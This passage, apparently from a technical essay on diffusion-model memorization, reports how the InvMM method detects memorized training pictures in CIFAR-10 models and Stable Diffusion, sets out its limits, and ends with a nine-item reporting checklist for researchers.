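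InvMM was tested on pictures whose memorization status was known from other evidence. For a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, the test used 99 training pictures that had turned up among a million random samples and 1,000 other training pictures. At a false-positive rate of 1%, InvMM detected 89.9% of the memorized pictures, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary training loss. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it detected 84.2% of 76 known cases. The 1% limit allowed no false positives there, because only 50 ordinary pictures were used for comparison. Given the training captions, both InvMM and the training loss detected every case, so InvMM's advantage on this model is that it works without a caption.

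Ma and colleagues also varied memorization directly. Lower scores mean more memorization, and the scores fell as expected when they trained for longer or repeated pictures in the training set. Dataset size had little effect when each picture received the same number of passes. The erasure studies include no comparable test, which would require training models on increasing amounts of the concept, starting from none, and checking that the measure changes accordingly.

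The agreement varied between datasets. On faces repeated ten times in a set of 2,500, the pictures with the lowest scores overlapped by 85% with those that appeared in 10,000 random samples. For another set of 6,000 faces, the overlap was 19%, possibly because the 10,000 samples missed some memorized pictures.

A low score doesn't prove that a picture was in the training set. Some held-out faces scored as more memorized than some training faces, and the model reproduced those held-out faces almost identically. It can't have stored pictures it never received, though it may have seen similar ones. Anyone making a claim about a particular training picture should therefore score comparable held-out pictures first. A high score doesn't prove that a picture wasn't memorized either, because the method searches only Gaussian distributions with independent entries, and Ma and colleagues saw signs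 that the true set of suitable noises is more complicated.

For Stable Diffusion, the method also fits a prompt, which the score doesn't count. Each of the prompt's 75 positions holds a mixture of real word vectors, for a total of 57,600 numbers, or 3.5 times the size of the latent. At the setting Ma and colleagues adopted, replacing the mixtures with actual words produced unrelated pictures, so the mixtures carried some information that the words did not. The prompt can't store the picture freely, because the mixtures must stay within the region spanned by real word vectors and one prompt distribution has to work for every noise draw.

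### A reporting checklist

Authors can supply these items with a modest amount of extra computing, and reviewers can ask for them.

1. List every array needed to regenerate the picture, with its shape and precision. Give $k/d$ and the total bits.
2. State the model version, sampler, number of steps, solver settings, caption and guidance scale, separately for inversion and regeneration. Say whether you chose them before seeing the results.
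3. Report the autoencoder floor on the same pictures, and measure fidelity in the latent as well as in pixels.
4. Run the unmodified model and a matched reference set, and publish the fidelity of both.
5. Run a target or a network for which success can't reflect knowledge, such as a concept introduced after training or an untrained denoiser.
6. Publish raw noise statistics beside any ratio, including length, spread by region and correlations, with random draws as the baseline.
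7. Keep the weights and caption fixed, replace the fitted numbers with fresh noise, and report how often the content survives.
8. Report every picture attempted, including failures, and fix the seeds in advance.
9. For a claim about a particular training picture, score comparable held-out pictures too.
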